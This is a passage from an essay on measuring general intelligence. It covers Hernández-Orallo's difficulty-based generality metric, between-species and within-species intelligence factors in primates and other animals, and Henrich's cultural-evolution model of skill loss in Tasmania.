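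Changing the machine can alter the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But as Hernández-Orallo explains, Legg and Hutter put complexity in an exponent, so a change of twenty bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that this dependence on the machine makes intelligence on their definition "entirely subjective". One could look for a natural machine, for instance one that a short program on some standard machine can imitate, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that somebody would then have to choose the standard machine.

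Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the answer, but nobody can ever be sure that it has reached it. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) treats the measure as a definition and not a test. It describes a prototype test, built on related principles, that gave humans and simple learning programs the same exercises. The humans did not clearly outscore the programs, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this to mean that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They also point out that a person would typically score much better on an exercise shown as a picture than on the same exercise shown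 as a string of characters; an envoy without eyes might fail both versions.

### Success plotted against difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. They don't require it to solve everything, because no agent with a finite brain and limited time can. A savant could therefore be more capable but less general than an assistant that can do every simple errand and nothing else.

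They show why difficulty matters with two imaginary agents that each get 15 of 24 items right. The first fails every item of one type, even the easy ones. The second does well on the easy items and fails the hardest, so it is more general when difficulty is taken into account. If difficulty is ignored, the first looks more general, because it gets some items right in every task while the second fails two tasks completely.

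Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve, and the agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh.

If an agent solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, M equals Ψ²/2, the smallest value that the area allows. Spread, S, measures how far the agent is from that ideal, and generality, Γ, is its inverse:

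S = √(2M − Ψ²), Γ = 1/S.

Suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder has Ψ = 5 and M = 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level also has Ψ = 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. An agent that fails everything below 5 and solves everything above 5 also has Ψ = 5, but its spread is √50, or about 7.1.

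Raw generality can mislead when capability is very low. If welding makes up one task in a hundred at every level of difficulty, the robot that can only weld has a capability of 0.1 and a spread of about 1, so its raw generality would be five times that of the agent that solves half of everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define a normalised generality that corrects for this. It is +1 for an agent that solves everything up to a limit, 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, such as the welding robot, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks.

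Their printed formula for this normalised measure can't be right. For difficulties from 0 to q, it amounts to

−√(S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)) − 1),

which takes the square root of a negative number whenever an agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, as most of their subjects do. Removing the root gives 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ)), which has the intended range. So does taking the root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign. The two repairs agree about −1, 0 and +1 but not about the values between, so the published averages are best treated as approximate.

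### What happens when agents are averaged

Suppose two perfectly general agents have difficulty limits of 2 and 8. Both solve everything up to 2, only the second solves everything from 2 to 8, and neither solves anything harder. Their average curve is 1 up to difficulty 2, ½ from 2 to 8, and 0 after that. It has Ψ = 5 and M = 17, which gives a spread of √(34 − 25) = 3. Each agent has a spread of 0, so the average looks less general than either agent.

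A general rule follows from the definitions, because the Ψ and M of an average curve are the averages of the members' own values:

(spread of the average curve)² = average of the members' squared spreads + variance of their capabilities.

In the example, this is 0 + 9 = 9. Differences in capability between members always make the average curve look less general. If a species' average curve has a low spread, its members' spreads must be low on average, though a few members may be exceptions. We can infer much less from a high spread, because the members may each be perfectly general but have different limits.

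The composite reading credits a kind with every task that some member can do, so pooling has the opposite effect. Suppose one robot can do every welding task and another every bookkeeping task, and each trade makes up half the tasks at every level. Each robot has a spread of 5 and a normalised generality of 0. But one or the other can do any given task, so the pair has a capability of 10 and a spread of 0.

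### People, programs, rats and macaques

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to collect as many yellow dots as possible. They graded the mazes by features such as size and the number of steps needed. Average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13 per cent of people scored below 0, meaning that they failed more on the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance, so there was no dominant *g*, but some individuals were still very general. However, they were general only at solving mazes, and solving every maze up to some difficulty doesn't establish that a person can also do a different kind of task, such as keeping accounts.

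A test of letter series compared 48 people with 12 programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reproduce one series, a, d, g, j, in which the next letter is m. The difficulty of a series depended on the length of the shortest method for solving it and the computing time that method needs, not on how many people got it right. The people's average normalised generality was 0.45. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that used such steps but failed simple ones that followed a different pattern.

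Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already met, as the number of earlier odours rose towards 72. Their success declined slightly, starting early and continuing through the test, and their average normalised generality was only 0.28. Knowing a rat's capability and the number of odours was therefore not enough to predict whether it would choose correctly. Researchers often score this test by counting correct choices in a row, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails, but rats that behaved this way would have been highly general.

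For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused data that Rajalingham and colleagues had collected from humans, macaques and six artificial neural networks. Each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. The analysis treated 1,472 anonymous people as one respondent and five macaques as another, so it didn't measure how general any particular person was. The pooled humans had the highest capability and generality, followed by the network GoogLeNet. Averaging people with different capabilities can only have increased the human spread, so it doesn't explain their lead. Capability and generality were closely correlated (0.92), which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think may be partly because the test covered a narrow range of difficulties.

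Averaging may explain an opposite result. On a set of simple learning tasks, a group of humans and a group of programs using a standard method called Q-learning had similar capabilities, but the programs looked more general. The programs probably differed less from one another than the people did. If so, the human average would look less general even if each person were as general as each program.

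Capability and generality were usually only weakly related, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 in nine of the paper's 13 analyses. How difficult a task an agent can handle is therefore usually a poor guide to how reliably it handles easier ones. All the AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the results can't show how general current ones are.

### Who decides what is difficult

These measures depend on a difficulty scale, which can itself depend on how other agents perform. Seven of the 13 analyses based difficulty on scores, not on the tasks themselves. In two computer chess championships, for example, a game counted as harder if the opponent finished with more points. A program's measured generality could therefore change if different rivals entered, even if the program stayed the same.

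A scale based on the tasks avoids this, but there may be several plausible ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most like it belong to another species. On another, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many yes-or-no questions to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, on the second. The most general program also changed, and the correlation between capability and generality went from −0.32 to 0.11.

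Changing the difficulty scale can change the result even if the tasks stay in the same order. The agent that solves everything up to 5 and the agent that solves half of everything both have a capability of 5. If each difficulty h is replaced by h²/10, the scale still runs from 0 to 10, but the task at 5 moves to 2.5. The first agent's capability then falls to 2.5, while the second's stays at 5. The first agent's spread remains 0 because it still solves every task up to its limit. Calling an agent perfectly general therefore requires agreement only on the order of difficulty, but intermediate values of generality and all comparisons of capability also require agreement on how far apart the tasks are in difficulty.

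Hernández-Orallo proposes basing a task's difficulty on the complexity of its simplest solution. The choice of reference machine still matters, but the fixed number of bits is added to the difficulty, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula it multiplies the weights. This makes the result more stable for capable agents, because a small shift is a small part of their scale. He accepts that two machines might still give very different scales, and that this would affect the less capable agents most.

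### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any ranking of all intelligent beings from less to more intelligent would be arbitrary. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but hold that there is no correct way to classify or weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments. One model might give a being an overall score of 3.56, they write, while an equally plausible model gives a very different score.

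Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People find learning a language easy and abstract logic hard, and they would achieve very little in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability at some things but mistakes that few humans would make. They argue that such mistakes don't disprove a system's general intelligence, just as being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't disprove a person's. A high IQ score is also weak evidence that a machine has broad abilities, even if it is better evidence for a human.

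Their argument is persuasive against a single ranking of everything, but some comparisons don't depend on how the tasks are weighted. Of the four aliens described earlier, Alien 4 passed tasks A to E and Alien 1 passed only A and B, so Alien 4 ranks higher as long as every task counts for something. But Alien 3 passed E and F, so it could rank above Alien 4 if F counted for enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that a chess program is narrower than a human on almost any plausible measure.

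Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that two agents can be safely ranked by capability if both are perfectly general on the same difficulty scale, because the more capable one then solves everything the other does. The less general the agents are, the less we can infer about which tasks each can do by comparing their capabilities. A strange intelligence's successes would probably look scattered on a scale based on what humans find difficult, and human successes might look just as scattered on a scale based on what it finds difficult.

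The measure can also quantify the effect of occasional absurd mistakes. Suppose an agent fails one task in twenty at every level up to 8, and every task above that. Its capability is 7.6, and its normalised generality, calculated without the root in the formula, is 0.83. This result fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that a few easy failures don't rule out general intelligence, but still distinguishes the agent from one that never fails below its limit.

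A set of tasks graded by difficulty could show how hard a task the envoy can manage and whether it reliably solves easier ones, without testing another alien. The results would cover only the types of task in the set and, as in the experiments above, would describe what the envoy can do now. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the same approach could measure the ability to learn, with difficulty depending on how much training and help an agent receives. For the robot that can only weld, the tasks would then be lessons in other trades. Some lessons would require others first, so a single ranking from easy to hard would no longer be enough.

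## Comparing species by testing their members

Researchers compare chimpanzees with macaques by testing some of each and combining the scores. They can then look for general intelligence at two levels. Within a species, they ask whether the animals that do best on one task also tend to do best on others. If so, the common factor is *g*, as it is in humans. Between species, they ask whether the species that do best on one task also tend to do best on others. Fernandes (2020) calls this between-species factor *G*, with a capital letter.

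### How g and G can disagree

Suppose that three animals from each of two species take a memory test and a puzzle test.

| Species | Each animal's scores (memory, puzzles) | Species average |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) | (2, 6) |
| Y | (5, 1), (6, 2), (7, 3) | (6, 2) |

Within each species, an animal that scores one point higher on memory also scores one point higher on puzzles, so the two tests correlate perfectly, at +1. But the species with the better average memory has the worse average on puzzles, so the averages correlate at −1. (With only two species, averages that differ on both tests always correlate at +1 or −1, so a real study needs many more species.) If a researcher analysed all six animals together, ignoring species, the correlation would be −0.71, even though it is positive within each species.

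This pattern could easily arise in nature. Species X might live on nuts that are hard to open and species Y on fruit scattered over a wide area, while in both species animals that were well fed when young do better at everything.

The reverse can also happen. If the scores were (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) in one species and (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5) in the other, the averages would be (2, 2) and (6, 6). The second species would be better at both tasks, but within each species the animals with the best memories would be the worst at puzzles, so there would be a *G* but no *g*.

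Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring how traits go together in individuals from how they go together in group averages. This mistake is easy to make about animal intelligence because researchers use nearly the same word and the same statistics at both levels. Fernandes, for example, writes that the findings about *G* in primates "replicate" the evidence for *g* within many mammal species. The findings resemble each other, but neither could confirm the other without evidence of a shared cause, such as a brain feature that varies both between and within species.

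### Differences between primate species

Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, pooled decades of laboratory experiments on 24 genera of non-human primates. A genus is a set of closely related species, such as the macaques. The experiments used nine types of problem, including moving food around obstacles, choosing which of several crossed strings leads to food, and remembering where an experimenter hid something. These problems came in 30 versions, and Deaner and colleagues ranked genera against each other only if experimenters had tested them with almost identical procedures.

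Their statistical model treats the performance of a genus in one procedure as a sum of three parts:

Z = θ + η + ε.

Here θ is the overall ability of the genus, η is any special strength or weakness it has at that type of problem, and ε is error. None of the η terms differed reliably from zero, although they would matter a great deal if each genus had its own specialities. A simpler model with only θ and ε correctly ordered 194 of 229 pairs of genera (85 per cent), and adding η did not improve on that. The great apes did better overall than every other group of primates, although macaques beat all three great ape genera in one procedure.

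Deaner and colleagues estimated the scores from the same comparisons that produced the 85 per cent figure, so it shows how consistent the rankings were, not how well the scores would predict new experiments. Some of the rankings also rest on very few animals. In a 1932 experiment on remembering where food was, orangutans came first among 12 genera, but the experimenters tested only one orangutan, along with one chimpanzee, one gorilla and one gibbon.

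In 2007, Deaner and three colleagues reported that overall brain size predicted such scores better than brain size relative to the body. According to Grand Valley State University, Deaner says that some correction for body size is probably still needed. He points out that elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, and that men generally have larger brains than women although there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. The elephants are better evidence than the sex difference, because a comparison within one species may not show how brain size matters between species.

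Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used reports of primate behaviour, mostly from outside laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years for cases of primates inventing a new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and took cases of deception from an existing collection. They corrected each species' totals for how much researchers had studied it. Across 62 species, the five measures all correlated positively with one another, at 0.51 to 0.74. A single component, the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation, accounted for 65 per cent of the variance.

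Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they repeated the analysis without the great apes, in which observers might be readier to see cleverness than in lemurs. Species with high scores also tended to do well in the laboratory, and the scores accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the performance measure that Deaner and others had compiled. This agreement between two very different methods is probably the best evidence that *G* in primates reflects something real.

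It is less clear what the species' scores imply about any one animal. A total of reported cases combines the behaviour of many animals, so it is close to the composite reading, which credits a species with whatever some member can do. A species could score highly on all five measures even if some members used tools, others deceived their neighbours, and none did both. Reader and colleagues urge caution in comparing their factor with human *g*, because they found the associations across species, not within them.

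Related species are also not independent data points. Suppose that ten species of ape all use tools and deceive each other, and ten species of lemur do neither. If all ten ape species inherited both abilities from one ancestor, the abilities may have appeared together only once, possibly by coincidence, and the twenty species would not be twenty separate pieces of evidence that the two tend to occur together.

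Biologists deal with this by comparing the differences that arose each time the family tree branched, so that shared ancestry counts only once. When Reader and colleagues did this, the component's share of the variance fell from 65 to 53 per cent. Deception became less closely tied to the component, and its loading fell from 0.74 to 0.55. When they also included diet and group size, the corrected data split into two components. Shared ancestry therefore explains part of the original pattern, but much of it remains. They also infer that high scores evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes, which makes coincidence less likely.

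### Differences between members of one species

Researchers have reported a *g* factor in mice, dogs, several primates and some birds. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, it typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in performance, which is close to the usual human figure. One of the primate studies, *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009), gave a large set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, because most earlier work had studied rodents or compared species with each other.

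Burkart and colleagues reviewed such work in 2017 and concluded that it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They added that researchers had yet to validate the factor, especially in primates, by showing that it behaves as general intelligence should. One of the 28 commentaries published with their article is titled *G but not g*, and the title of another is a question about whether *G* and *g* are two markers of a general ability "or none". More recent work on dogs has the same limitation. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor but describes it as "only a statistical construct" until further evidence supports calling it general intelligence.

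Poirier (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, analysed the correlations between tasks instead of the factors that other researchers had extracted from them. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Poirier regards this as fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

A correlation that low may seem hard to reconcile with a factor that accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, but the two figures are compatible. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, the largest component accounts for

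(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variance. With five tests and r = 0.185, this is (1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5, or about 35 per cent. Five tests with no correlation at all would still give 20 per cent, because each test makes up a fifth of the total. So much of the impressive figure comes from using few tests. In Spearman's model, where the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, *g* would account for only 18.5 per cent of the variance if all the loadings were equal. That is less than half the usual human figure.

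On the other hand, 0.185 may understate the correlation between the underlying abilities, because chance affects an animal's score on any given day. Thornton and Lukas, in *Individual variation in cognitive performance*, collected results from a hard version of a test in which animals search for hidden objects. Seven of the nine chimpanzees tested five times or fewer never failed, but all five tested more than five times failed at least once. A few trials are therefore a poor guide to an animal's ability. If animals' scores on each task correlated at only 0.5 with their scores on a retest, an observed correlation of 0.185 between tasks would correspond to one of 0.37 between the underlying abilities.

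Chance also helps explain why *G* can look stronger than *g*. A species' average or total combines results from many animals, so much of the luck cancels out. The correlations Reader and colleagues found between species average about 0.6, more than three times Poirier's figure, but we can't conclude from this that species differ in a more general way than individuals do.

Even if two species both show a clear *g*, it might have different causes in each. *Intra-individual variation* mentions a proposal that test scores in other animals depend more on learning by association, while humans more often work out rules. Flaim (2020) reviews sets of tests for animals, finds the results inconsistent, and suggests redesigning the tests to make species easier to compare.

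Esther Herrmann and colleagues produced data in 2007 that allow a comparison of both levels. They gave the same set of physical and social tasks to young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. As Thornton and Lukas summarise the results, the children consistently beat the chimpanzees on the social tasks but not on the physical ones. The species therefore differed in one area and not in general. (The chimpanzees were orphans living in sanctuaries, and upbringing affects such scores.)

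A later analysis of individual scores in the same data found little support for a single *g*. The best model for the children had separate spatial, physical and social factors. For the chimpanzees, it had one factor for physical and social skill together and another for spatial skill. The division between social and physical tasks is therefore important for describing how children differ from chimpanzees, but not how the chimpanzees differ from each other. Someone who had studied only the chimpanzees might have expected a species that was better at social tasks to be better at physical ones too.

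Individuals within a species can also differ in how general their intelligence is. Jennifer Vonk and Daniel Povinelli analysed how seven chimpanzees did on 136 tasks over more than ten years. One female, Megan, generally did better than the others and was about equally accurate on physical and social tasks. Others seemed better at one kind of task than the other.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all. On his view, goldfish may fail a test that monkeys pass because the goldfish were not hungry, could not see the signal well, or could not make the required movement. He proposed that researchers assume equal intelligence, as a null hypothesis, until they have ruled out all such explanations.

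The hypothesis is useful because a failure is ambiguous. Thornton and Lukas found that a quarter of the animals that failed one kind of tool-choice test had chosen wrongly every time. An animal that was guessing would have been right about half the time, so these animals had probably learned to follow a misleading cue. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend giving every subject the same abstract task through an interface suited to its senses and movements. They suggest that a fair interface must neither reveal part of the solution nor hide information about the task.

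It is hard to tell when an interface is fair. Pigeons seem to do very well in a test of mirror self-recognition, in which an animal should use a mirror to find a mark on its own body, but only after intensive training that may have taught them the answer. Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues note in *Mapping Intelligence* that researchers have few sets of tests they can use across species.

Deaner and colleagues have a good reply to Macphail. Bad eyesight or a dislike of the food might explain why a genus does badly in one experiment, but is much less likely to explain poor results in nine types of experiment. They chose primates partly because most rely on vision and are good with their hands, so the same procedures suit most of them. Their results concern only primates, but they still challenge Macphail, because a single genuine difference among non-human vertebrates would refute his claim.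 A defender could still say that some genera are more nervous around human experimenters, which might affect every test. The reports that Reader and colleagues collected are harder to explain in that way, since many describe animals going about their lives.

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species*, accept half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no qualitative differences among non-human vertebrates, meaning no cognitive capacity that some species have and others lack. But they think species differ quantitatively, mainly in how far experimenters have to adjust the context before the animals succeed. Whether this counts as a difference in intelligence depends on the definition. If intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, as Chollet holds, then a species that needs far more practice or help to learn the same skill is less intelligent,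 even if its members eventually learn it.

Evidence for a *G* covering all animals remains poor. In the studies that Thornton and Lukas compiled, only 16 of 42 species had been given more than one of four types of test, and doing well on one type did not predict doing well on another. They suspect that differences in experimental design hid any general differences between species, so this result doesn't support Macphail's view much either.

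### Exceptional animals

Some of the best-known evidence about animal minds comes from single animals. Alex, an African grey parrot, learned to name objects and colours in English. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with symbols on a keyboard. Thornton and Lukas observe that people often take such animals as evidence of what their whole species can do.

They compare this to alien scientists who visit London in the summer of 2012 and test twenty randomly chosen humans. Most swim badly, but one happens to be the Olympic champion Michael Phelps. The aliens conclude from his performance that humans are astonishingly good swimmers and must have evolved to swim. Their sample was reasonable, but they based their conclusion on its best member and ignored the other nineteen.

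Some researchers defend the practice by saying that one convincing success shows that an ability is within a species' capacity. Thornton and Lukas reply that this is true only "in a trivial sense". It is true on the best-member reading, but people usually want to know what parrots in general can do, and one parrot's success doesn't show that.

Comparing species by their best members is also unfair if researchers have tested more of one species than of another. Suppose 2 per cent of the animals in each of two species can solve a given problem. If a laboratory tests five animals of the first species and a hundred of the second, its chance of finding at least one that succeeds is about 10 per cent for the first species and 87 per cent for the second. The laboratory would probably report the capacity only in the second species, although it is equally common in both.

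An animal may also pass a test without understanding it. In many experiments an animal chooses between two options over ten trials, and the same rule is correct each time. If it repeats a choice that brought food and switches after one that didn't, it can get nine or ten right. Thornton and Lukas suggest giving each animal one trial on each of many tests, so that it can't learn the answer along the way.

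Deaner and colleagues tried to keep exceptional animals from distorting their averages. They left out five squirrel monkeys because these had been the best performers in a colony of 40. In the 1932 memory experiment, monkeys that failed after a short delay usually didn't go on to longer ones, so an average for the long delays would have included only the better monkeys. Deaner and colleagues therefore gave the missing monkeys 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

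An exceptional animal's achievement may come from unusual talent or from unusual treatment. Thornton and Lukas mention Akira Haraguchi, who can recite pi to 83,431 decimal places after years of training, and ask what this reveals about human memory. It would reveal a good deal about what the typical person could learn if most people could do it with the same training, but it would mainly be a fact about Haraguchi if hardly anyone could. The same uncertainty applies to Kanzi, who grew up among people who used symbols with him every day.

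Testing whether a talent is typical of a species means giving ordinary members the same training as talented ones. In a 2021 experiment, Claudia Fugazza and colleagues spent three months teaching the names of toys to 34 ordinary pet dogs and to six dogs that already knew many toy names. All six experienced dogs learned the new names, but only one of the 34 others did. Both groups had the same training in the experiment, so it can't explain the difference, though earlier experience may have helped the six. The six can't show how common the talent is, because the researchers had searched for two years to find them. If the 34 were a random sample of pet dogs, one success would put the share that can learn names in this way between about 0.1 and 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. So "dogs can learn the names of objects" is true on the best-member reading, but probably false on the typical-member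 reading, at least for this amount of training.

### What one envoy can show

The alien envoy that learned Portuguese in a month is a sample of one. Suppose for now that its people picked it at random. If less than 5 per cent of them could do what the envoy did, the chance of picking one who could would have been below 5 per cent, so we can reject those shares at 95 per cent confidence. The envoy's success is compatible at that level with any share from 5 to 100 per cent.

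Five per cent is the lower limit, and the best guess is higher. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, one success raises the probability that most of the aliens have the ability from 50 to 75 per cent. Other knowledge can make a single case much stronger evidence. A biologist who dissects one bird of a new species and finds a heart doesn't need to dissect a second, because all known birds have hearts and couldn't live without them. Fugazza's dogs show that learning ability can vary far more within a species. Nobody knows whether the ability to learn a language in a month varies among the aliens as little as having a heart does among birds, or as much as the ability to learn the names of toys does among dogs.

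Testing more aliens would narrow the range quickly. If n randomly chosen aliens all succeed, the lower limit is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.05.

| Random aliens tested, all successful | Lowest share of able aliens at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

But nobody chooses an envoy at random. If a race of a million held a competition and sent the winner, the envoy's success would show only that the race has at least one able member, since the winner would succeed even if no other member could. If the race had instead sent its least able member, the same success would imply that every member could do as well. Scientists studying the race would therefore learn more by asking how it chose the envoy than by giving the envoy forty more puzzles.

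## How much of human intelligence belongs to culture

Even an envoy picked at random would bring more to Earth than natural talent, because its people would have spent years teaching it. The same goes for every human who has taken an intelligence test. A woman who solves an equation uses notation that mathematicians took centuries to develop and that she would almost certainly never have invented herself. Some researchers conclude that human achievements reveal much more about the intelligence of populations whose members learn from one another than about the intelligence of any single member.

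### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly with stories of European explorers who starved in places where other people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1861 and ran short of food at Cooper Creek on the way back. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them fish, and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. When the gifts stopped, the explorers gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but seem to have skipped the steps that make it safe. Badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

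Burke and Wills were capable adults with every reason to think hard, so their story is good evidence that intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge. It doesn't show what people can do without culture, because they had plenty of it, though it suited Melbourne better than Cooper Creek. They were also exhausted and had a few weeks to learn what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

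Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarise Henrich's explanation of human success. Someone improves a tool or a method, a person in a later generation improves it again, and eventually it is better than anything one person could produce in a lifetime. Henrich calls this process cumulative cultural evolution and thinks it did more than innate cleverness to make humans dominant. He also thinks people often follow a good practice without knowing why it works.

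Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich applied the argument to inventors in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* restates the thesis that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. New ideas come from small improvements, lucky accidents and combinations of older ideas. The number a society produces depends on how well connected its members are, how accurately they copy, and how much their knowledge and habits differ.

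Comparing people to neurons is useful but goes too far. If Charles Darwin had not found natural selection, someone else probably would have, since Alfred Russel Wallace did. But Wallace understood the idea himself, while no neuron understands a thought. A society may be able to spare any one inventor and still need members who can invent. *Not by transmission alone* points out that most research on cultural evolution has concentrated on how ideas spread and survive, not on how people come up with them.

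### Skill loss in Tasmania

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of this process to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tool than mainland Australians and had stopped making some they once made. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks they probably also lost warm clothing and fishing, though some archaeologists doubt that they ever fished.

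In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better through luck or experiment. Two numbers describe the copying:

- α is how far the most common result falls short of the original.
- β is how much the results vary from one learner to another.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The best of N people is then ahead of the average by about β ln N. The average copy falls short of the original by α − βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δz̄, is the best person's lead minus the copying loss:

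Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln N).

Average skill therefore grows only if

N > e^(α/β − ε).

Suppose a hard skill, such as making a fine net, has α/β = 8, and an easy one has α/β = 5. The hard skill needs about 1,670 learners to avoid decline, and the easy one about 83. If the number of learners, N, falls from 4,000 to 800, the hard skill begins to decline while the easy one keeps improving. Henrich roughly estimates that N was 800 in Tasmania at European contact, based on a population of 4,000. The model would also explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while other technologies disappeared.

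Everyone in the model has the same ability to learn. Two populations with equally able members can therefore end up with very different toolkits, so we can't infer from a society's technology how intelligent its members are. Henrich describes skill as the joint product of social conditions and human cognitive abilities, which he takes to be the same in all populations.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the result depends on learners copying the best person. If children copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the effect disappears. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that a little copying of the best is enough. If learners copy the best person a share p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

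Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)].

Any p above zero leaves the threshold where it was and only slows the change. The reply is right about the equation, and it is plausible that people sometimes copy experts, but if p is very small, the change might be too slow to matter.

The critics have a stronger case about Tasmania itself. Bone points are the only artefact the islanders are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Yet the islanders went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. Henrich calls the canoes crude, while his critics call them seaworthy. Henrich and his co-authors left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

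Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, and only two supported the population-size explanation. Henrich and colleagues answer that a census is the wrong measure, because population size in the theory means the number of people who share information, and neighbouring groups often share it. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found that smaller populations improved most in a later experiment with paper planes.

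How much population size matters is therefore uncertain. According to *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014), the answer also depends on how one defines complexity. But the broader argument about culture depends only on people learning such skills from other people, which neither side doubts.

### Thinking skills that people learn

Culture supplies ways of thinking as well as tools and facts. Nobody is born able to read, but someone who has learned to read can go on to study almost anything. Henrich thinks that natural selection gave humans special mental abilities for learning from one another, such as imitating and working out what other people believe. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that children acquire these abilities too from the people around them, and she calls the abilities "cognitive gadgets". On her view, genes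 provide a modest starter kit: a tolerant temperament, a tendency to pay attention to other people, and unusually powerful general mechanisms of learning, memory and mental control.

Clarke and Heyes support this with evidence about imitation. Psychologists once believed that newborns copy gestures, but a study that tested more than 100 infants with 11 gestures found no imitation at one, three, six or nine weeks. In a study of two-year-old twins, genes accounted for only 30 per cent of the differences in their ability to imitate, and the environment that twins share accounted for 42 per cent. The infant study is better evidence for Heyes's claim, because the twin figures describe differences between children. As with *g*, an inherited mechanism that every child has would not show up in them.

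If Heyes is right, even more of human intelligence comes from culture than Henrich supposes. But an ability that comes from culture can still belong to a person. A woman who learned algebra at school could do it alone on a desert island. Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that individual intelligence has collective preconditions. This may well be true, but the preconditions of an ability need not be part of whatever has the ability. Heyes's starter kit also includes powerful general learning, so her account still needs a capacity in the individual.

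### Intelligence as a property of an agent in a context

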